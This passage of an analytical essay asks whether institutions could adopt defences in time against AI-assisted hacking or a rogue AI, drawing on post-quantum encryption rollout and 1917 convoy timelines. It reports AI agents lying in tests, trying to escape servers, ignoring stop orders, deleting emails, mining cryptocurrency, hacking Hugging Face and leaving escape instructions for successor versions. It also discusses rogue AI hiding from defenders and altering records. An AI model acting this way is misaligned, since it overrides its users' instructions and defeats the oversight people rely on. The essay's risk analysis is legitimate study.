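Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Both companies moved the target for their own switch, which is still unfinished, from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, and they plan to finish critical systems earlier. The standards had been available for more than two years, so the longer schedule probably reflected priorities more than technical limits. The people who knew most about the weaknesses also chose the earliest date, which suggests they took their own warning seriously.

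| Who or what | Date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Browsers and similar software connecting to Cloudflare | February 2026 | Measured: over 60% support it |
| Website servers | August 2026 | Measured: 11% protected |
| Leaders in PwC's survey | October 2026 | Self-reported: 21% putting measures in place |
| New purchases for US national security systems | From January 1, 2027 | Rule not yet in force |
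| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027 | Planned |
| Google | 2029 | Planned |
| US federal agencies | 2030, moved up from 2035 | Required by executive order |

*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) gives the dates for Google and the US government. President Trump signed the executive order in June, so the government was already speeding up before the December announcements.

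R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) notes the odd contrast between the NSA's urgent headline and its list of steps, which begins with an inventory of existing encryption. That order is sensible, because nobody can replace encryption without knowing where it is, but for most organizations an inventory is still a long way from a working defense. Starting the list there also suggests that some owners of highly sensitive networks had not finished their inventories more than two years after the post-quantum standards appeared.

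The companies did not name the affected algorithms or say exactly when they had found the weaknesses, so outsiders cannot tell how long the government took to act. Soghoian (2026) complained in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that people without solid information were panicking, and that upgrading computers in a panic is expensive. The experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, urged speed for sensitive and complex systems and a "measured approach" for most others.

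Secrecy was reasonable because publishing the methods would have helped attackers before defenders could switch. It had also been reasonable at first with Window, the foil that Britain hid from Germany. Soghoian, citing Reuters, adds that by December 7 NSA had also made the AI companies stop their cryptography research. He thinks such a ban is unwise and would not work. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whom Anthropic and OpenAI cite in their statement, also argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

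An organization could also have had an honest reason to wait. According to Otto, Anthropic published research that same week that weakened the mathematics behind the new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The company found no practical way to break them but was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. NIST (2026) reviewed the work, remained confident in its standards and told organizations to "aggressively accelerate."

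Using both kinds of encryption together largely resolves the worry about key exchange. In the combined method that Cloudflare describes, an attacker has to break both the old method and ML-KEM to recover the key. If each independently had a 10 percent chance of failing over some period, the chance of both failing would be 1 percent. The real chance is probably higher, since the same AI models could attack both, but it can't exceed the chance that ML-KEM fails. Doubt about ML-KEM is therefore a poor reason to keep using only the old method.

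### Warnings of AI-assisted hacking

Institutions were warned that AI would make ordinary hacking worse. The Five Eyes body said in June that this was months away, not years. On August 27, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies wrote in an open letter that there was "a limited window" to strengthen defenses, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The companies expected hospitals and water plants to be among the targets.

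The letter followed several breaches involving advanced AI models, including the one at Hugging Face. Its signatories predicted more frequent and more complicated attacks in the coming months, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. That schedule left a badly run organization too little time to rebuild its systems, but enough to install overdue updates and turn on two-factor login.

### Who adopts last

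Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, explain why many organizations neglect even these basic precautions. They divide companies by how they treat security. "Leading-edge" organizations, such as the largest technology companies, hire strong security teams and can change their systems quickly. "Trailing-edge" organizations run old software with too few security staff, and tend to raise security spending sharply only after a successful attack.

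British government figures they cite suggest the second group is large. Only 32 percent of UK businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 percent had adopted two-factor login, and 19 percent had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year, so at most 19 percent could have done all three. Many of these businesses are presumably small and hold little that a thief would want, so the figures don't mean that four-fifths of the economy was in serious danger.

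Neglecting security could be a rational choice for a firm that was not worth attacking. An attacker who expects to succeed with probability p and gain V will attack only if p × V is more than the attack costs. Suppose a small firm offers a 5 percent chance of stealing $20,000, for an expected gain of $1,000. An attack that takes $5,000 worth of a skilled person's time is not worth making. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the attack becomes worthwhile even though the firm has changed nothing.

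The firm's managers may not notice, because they judge the danger by how seldom anyone has attacked them. They also bear only part of the harm, since customers suffer when a thief takes their data. Murphy and Stone expect many of these firms to invest only after substantial damage. Their explanation fits late adopters in other fields, where a past without disasters makes precautions look wasteful. However, these managers were often right about the danger until AI changed the attackers' costs.

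Murphy and Stone draw on earlier work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, which found that when attackers and defenders both invest little, extra investment on both sides favors the attacker, who needs only one weakness that the defender has missed. When both invest heavily, extra investment favors the defender, who may eventually find nearly all the weaknesses in a system. Companies that continue to invest little in security therefore become more vulnerable as AI improves, even if the same AI helps Google and Microsoft protect themselves.

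AI could also make today's good practice for installing security updates too slow. Older research cited by Murphy and Stone found that turning a newly discovered weakness into a working attack took about three weeks on average. If attackers start when the update is released, a company that installs it within two weeks is protected about a week before the attack is ready. If AI lets attackers finish in two days, the same company is exposed for up to 12 days and would have to update seven times as fast to avoid that exposure.

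## Arguments over whether a rogue AI would be met in time

Nobody has fought a rogue AI, so people who predict how such a fight would go have to argue from other cases, such as wars, earlier technologies and minor accidents. Anyone who says that governments would defend themselves in time because Britain did in 1917 is assuming that governments would notice the attack and have a working defense, that someone would have the authority to order it, and that the AI would leave enough time to extend it to most of what needed protecting.

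Each of these assumptions about a successful defense needs its own scrutiny, because any one could fail while the others held. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the same point about predictions of catastrophe, arguing that evidence that AI could cause serious harm does not show that the harm would spread, or that people would fail to stop it and recover.

### Why defenders might act in time

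In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), Stefan Schubert argued that people who foresee a disaster often wrongly assume that everyone else will sleepwalk into it. He thinks this happens partly because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it. Forecasters also confuse predictions with warnings, which describe what will happen if nobody acts. One of his examples is Karl Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to prevent a revolution. Jellicoe's April 1917 forecast of defeat also fits, because the navy then changed its methods and losses fell.

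Readers replied with disasters that people had failed to prevent. Europe's diplomats had more than a month to stop the First World War, and the crew of the Titanic had over two and a half hours to fill its lifeboats. Schubert answered that people do sleepwalk into disasters, but less often than forecasters expect. Testing this would take a representative sample of past warnings, which nobody has. He also listed conditions that make sleepwalking more likely, including a danger that arrives too fast, is hard to observe or requires rivals to cooperate. He named artificial general intelligence as a possible example of a hard-to-observe danger, so his argument is less reassuring about a hidden AI than about an open attack.

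An open attack could change institutions quickly. After a self-copying program called a worm spread across the early internet in 1988, the US Defense Department's research agency set up the first Computer Emergency Response Team. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* says that governments effectively began treating cybersecurity as their concern the day after the worm. In Hawaii, commanders who had refused to spare liaison officers for the information center supplied them within a day or two of the Japanese attack.

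A rogue AI might also unite governments that normally compete. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, like earlier technologies. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they write that defense against a superintelligence would require humanity "to unite against a common enemy, so to speak," and to put AI under central control. They are wary of central control because they worry more about people misusing concentrated power. But it would also let a government respond quickly.

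Emergency powers could provide that control. The US president can invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, without waiting for a new law. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the act in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay for the same institute. They understand why such measures tempt officials, but prefer to strengthen hospitals, power grids and other likely targets in advance. An order from one senior official can speed things up, as Robert Gates showed with armored vehicles in 2007.

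Defenders would have their own AI systems, probably more than an early rogue AI could control. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that defenders can use AI to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before an attacker finds them. Defenders can also examine a suspect AI's internals and put safeguards outside it, such as controls on payments it might try to make. Many of these safeguards work against human criminals too, so organizations can install them before anyone knows whether a rogue AI will appear.

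*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* suggests that the first rogue AI might also be fairly weak, if it gambled on a small chance of success before its developer could replace it. Less capable systems would then tend to attack first, and their failures would show defenders what to fix.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect more time to adapt because organizations are slow to adopt technology. Electric power took nearly 40 years from Edison's first central generating station to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and how people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI systems to get important tasks only after proving reliable at minor ones, so if a robot told to fetch paperclips quickly stole them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone let it run a power grid.

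The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very fast progress, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption. Hospitals were slow to adopt AI tools for predicting sepsis, but one study found that 76 percent of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and growing numbers did so without involving their hospitals. The group is most concerned with AI companies, governments and armed forces. Little prevents an AI company from using its newest model as soon as it is ready.

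This reply is convincing about rogue AI, because the first dangerous system would probably appear inside a company that builds AI. If most organizations need years to reorganize around a useful technology, they may also need years to adopt a defense. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption."

Optimists can also point out that Britain adopted convoys before it ran out of food, and that the Allies closed the Atlantic air gap in time to avoid defeat there. But American forces in the Philippines surrendered before they had a complete warning system, and Germany lost the war despite reforming its air defenses. Both successes also came against an enemy that needed many months to win.

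### How much warning there might be

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first AI model that can do something dangerous and the spread of that ability to people who would misuse it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she explains that the cost of matching a model falls quickly after its release. A task that once needed one of the world's largest computing clusters can often run on a good gaming laptop a couple of years later. During the buffer, defenders know what to expect and can train power companies, build defensive software and plan for recovery.

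In 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that publicly available models were at most a few months behind the best ones. This is consistent with Toner, because many public models need much more than a laptop to run. But anyone who can rent the necessary computers could use a model as good as the current best within months, which leaves a power company with old equipment little time to prepare.

Toner applies her argument only to people who misuse AI. She is "much less sanguine" about an AI takeover, because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. Defenders also get a buffer only because the people who first have a dangerous model usually do not want to misuse it. If the newest model itself goes rogue, defenders get no buffer unless tests reveal the danger before it acts.

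Some writers hope that a smaller disaster, or "warning shot," would make governments act. *Warning shots* argues that governments may not need one, because concern about AI has grown very fast since the start of 2026 and job losses could add to the pressure. Its evidence for this growth is mainly the author's experience over more than 15 years. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* is less hopeful because several years of urgent warnings have not produced workable solutions.

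### Why the alarm might come too late

People might not notice a rogue AI until it was already hard to stop. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) predicts that loss of control will develop "gradually, and then suddenly," without the obvious warnings seen in films. Krueger (2026), in *Rogue AI is already here*, describes three incidents from successive weeks. One AI agent published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code. Another deleted emails in bulk while its user, a safety director at Meta, repeatedly told it to stop. A third, in China, diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Only the second agent clearly ignored an order to stop, and none did enough harm to alarm a defense ministry.

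In laboratory tests, AI systems have also lied to their developers and tried to escape from their servers. *Will there be warning shots?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says humanity met these signs with "a collective shrug" because the attempts were rare, the tests were contrived, and the models may have been playing a role. These are fair reasons not to treat one test as an emergency, but people could also use them to dismiss a real early warning.

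The July 2026 hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models got more attention. On August 3, state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about reports of earlier warning signs inside the company. One agent had left instructions for future versions of itself on how to escape OpenAI's infrastructure. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* notes that the officials had also known of the danger, because the risks were already public.

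In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, Liu (2026) suggests treating a government's delay over AI-controlled robots as over only when an institution takes a substantive step, such as changing an enforceable rule, starting a formal review or delivering material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. Liu also asks what share of the machines officials can see, because a government might respond quickly to reported cases while missing most of the others.

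Better reporting would help with that. Stix and colleagues point to a California law, Senate Bill 53, that includes loss of control among the incidents developers of advanced AI should identify and report. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that countries and companies share incident reports, as competing aircraft manufacturers pool accident data.

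But the companies may not be the first to notice. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tested rules for raising an international alarm on ten incidents. In one that met the criteria, more than 280 websites linked to Russian military intelligence planted propaganda for AI developers to collect as training data. In an audit, ten major chatbots repeated the network's claims 33 percent of the time. Intelligence analysts, journalists and outside auditors uncovered the operation, which data from the AI systems did not reveal. People were behind this attack, but a rogue AI could be just as hard to detect from a developer's records.

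Defenders might also have little time to learn from their losses. The Admiralty had about eleven weeks of experience with coal convoys before it approved ocean convoys. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests that an AI would need to copy itself and adapt outside its developer's control to cause a very large disaster. By then it might be too late to stop the AI.

The same essay cites a study of people skeptical about the danger from AI. They said even a series of incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion in damage would raise their estimate of the risk only from 0.10 to 0.25 percent. This could be a sign of inertia, but the skeptics may also have expected so many deaths to cause a strong public reaction, which would reduce the risk.

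A disaster could also make governments less able to respond to AI. According to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a pandemic created with AI's help might overwhelm governments while AI companies continued their work. It might also be hard to prove that AI had played a part.

### Rivals, laws and suspect helpers

One possible defense is to stop building more capable AI, but competition might prevent this even after a warning shot. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a mathematical model of the race to explain why. In a simplified version, a company gains W by winning the race, and a disaster costs everyone D. The company thinks its own AI has a probability a of being safe and its rival's has a probability b. The advantage of going first is

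W + (a − b) × D.

If the company thinks both systems are equally safe, D drops out of the calculation, so the prospect of a worse disaster does not change its choice. If it trusts its own AI more, a larger D gives it more reason to hurry. This result depends on companies deciding separately. According to the paper, a warning shot should help if it leads regulators to change the rewards, for example by making companies pay for the harm they cause.

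Narayanan and Kapoor argue that decades of accumulating "veto points" and procedures have weakened the American government's ability to act. Strengthening society against attack requires work from many agencies, hospitals and utilities. An emergency order avoids some of that work, but it applies only where the government has legal authority, and an AI may be running in several countries.

Defenders might also not know which of their own AI systems to trust, which is one reason Steven Byrnes is pessimistic about defending the world against out-of-control AI. Suppose a government runs 1,000 AI agents and a rogue has compromised 50 of them. A test that catches 90 percent of the compromised agents and wrongly flags 10 percent of the loyal ones would flag 45 compromised agents and 95 loyal ones. Shutting down all 140 would still leave five compromised agents running.

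The government could probably manage without 14 percent of its agents. The five that remained would be a serious problem if they controlled important systems, but a minor one if each had access only to a small task.

### How a rogue AI differs from a U-boat

A rogue AI's attack could be harder to detect than Germany's unrestricted submarine campaign. Germany announced the campaign, and the ships it sank failed to arrive. U-boats could mislead the Admiralty about their positions, but they could not alter its table of losses. An AI could steal data or take over accounts while the victim's computers kept working normally, and it might also change the records that defenders used to look for it.

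The number of U-boats changed slowly, because each new one needed a shipyard and a trained crew. An AI could copy itself as quickly as it found computers to run on, which could make partial protection much less useful. Every ship that joined a convoy in 1917 became safer, even if others still sailed alone. Against an AI, protecting nine data centers out of ten might achieve little if a copy in the tenth could start spreading again. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* calls the general form of this difficulty the "many-to-one" problem.

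Convoys were also an old method with recent results to support them. Most proposed defenses against a rogue AI have never been tested against one, so officials might have to learn whether a defense worked while expanding its use. Germany also had a government that could sign an armistice and order its submarines home, whereas it is unclear who could make such an agreement with a rogue AI or check that every copy obeyed it.

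Some differences between U-boats and a rogue AI would help defenders. Patrols struggled to find U-boats at sea, but a large AI model needs data centers, electricity and network connections, which people own and can cut off. A software fix can also protect millions of computers at little extra cost, whereas each convoy needed its own escorts. An industrial country built and supplied the U-boats, while an early rogue AI might have only what it could steal, earn or persuade people to provide.

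### A timing condition

A simple condition combines these arguments. Let r, d, f, i and e be the time that each stage of adoption adds: recognizing the defense, deciding on it, finding the resources, integrating it and extending it. Let T be the time from the start of the attack until the harm becomes irreversible. The defense can succeed only if

r + d + f + i + e < T.

In 1917, the Longhope conference took place 61 days after February 1. Jellicoe gave his approval 24 days later, the first American destroyers arrived 7 days after that, and the first regular homeward Atlantic convoy followed in another 20 days. Outward Atlantic convoys took up to 129 days more, which puts them at most 241 days after February 1. The authorities expected Britain to reach the limit of its endurance around November 1, or day 273. On these figures, the main Atlantic system was running about a month before the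 deadline.

Whether a defense arrives in time depends on the end date chosen. The reorganized Scandinavian convoys did not start until day 353, so Britain would have failed the test if survival had required complete coverage. It survived because the first convoys reduced losses and pushed the deadline back. Defenders therefore need to extend a defense only until it prevents defeat, but that point is hard to identify in advance.

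The table below applies the condition to a rogue AI, using illustrative numbers. The second column assumes AI makes recognizing and integrating the defense ten times as fast, because much of that work is analysis and software. The third assumes the defense can also spread ten times as fast, as a software update might. The fourth assumes officials have authority in advance and need only a day to use it. In the last column, the defense is already installed, and people only have to recognize the attack and switch the defense on.

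| Stage, in days | 1917 | Faster analysis and software | Faster rollout too | Authority in advance too | Installed beforehand |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Recognizing | 61 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Deciding | 24 | 24 | 24 | 1 | 1 |
| Finding resources | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Integrating | 20 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Extending | 129 | 129 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| **Total** | **241** | **168** | **52** | **29** | **7** |
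| In time if T is 3 weeks? | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| In time if T is 3 months? | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| In time if T is 2 years? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Faster analysis would remove only part of the delay, because the other stages would still take 160 days even if AI did all the recognizing and integrating instantly. Many capable AI systems would help much more if they could also speed up the rollout.

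In the three-month case, whether the defense arrives in time depends on how fast it can spread. An update that one company can send to all its customers might take days. New equipment, or a change that thousands of organizations have to approve, could take much longer than the 129 days in the table. Post-quantum encryption spread quickly among browsers but had reached only 11 percent of website servers two years after the standards appeared. If a defense against a rogue AI spread as slowly as post-quantum encryption did among servers, it would miss even the two-year deadline.

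Secrecy also changes the answer. If an AI acts unnoticed for h days, the condition becomes

h + r + d + f + i + e < T.

In 1917, the hidden period, h, was zero. Suppose an AI needs three months, or 91 days, to do irreversible harm and stays hidden for the first 60. Defenders then have 31 days left, which is enough for the 29-day response but no longer enough for the 52-day one. If the AI needs only three weeks and stays hidden for two of them, even the defense installed beforehand is too late, because it takes all seven of the remaining days.

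Defenders may also have to repeat the process. German air defenses adapted to Window in about a month. If a rogue AI found a way around each new defense in 30 days, a response that took 52 days would always be out of date, and one that took 29 would give one day of protection. Defenses that don't depend on the AI's methods, such as cutting the power to a data center, would last longer.

Optimists can answer that much of the work could begin before an attack. Stix and colleagues think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability," in which AI systems have enough abilities and access to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. They recommend emergency plans that are easy to carry out. A government that installed equipment and practiced with it in the years before an attack would be in the last column of the table.

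Those preparations would also have to keep up with the AI. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between what AI systems can do and how well people can control them, which widens whenever AI improves faster than the controls. A wider gap could mean T is getting shorter, so a plan that once left enough time might no longer do so. It does not necessarily mean control has failed, because the safeguards may have had margin to spare.

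Giving officials authority in advance saves 23 days in the table, enough to turn failure into success if an AI hides for 60 of its 91 days. But an official who can shut down a network within a day can also do it because of a false alarm. Automatic action makes most sense where a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse, such as suspending one agent's access. Shutting down a power grid would do far more harm, so governments would have good reason to require more evidence first, even though collecting it would use up some of the time saved.
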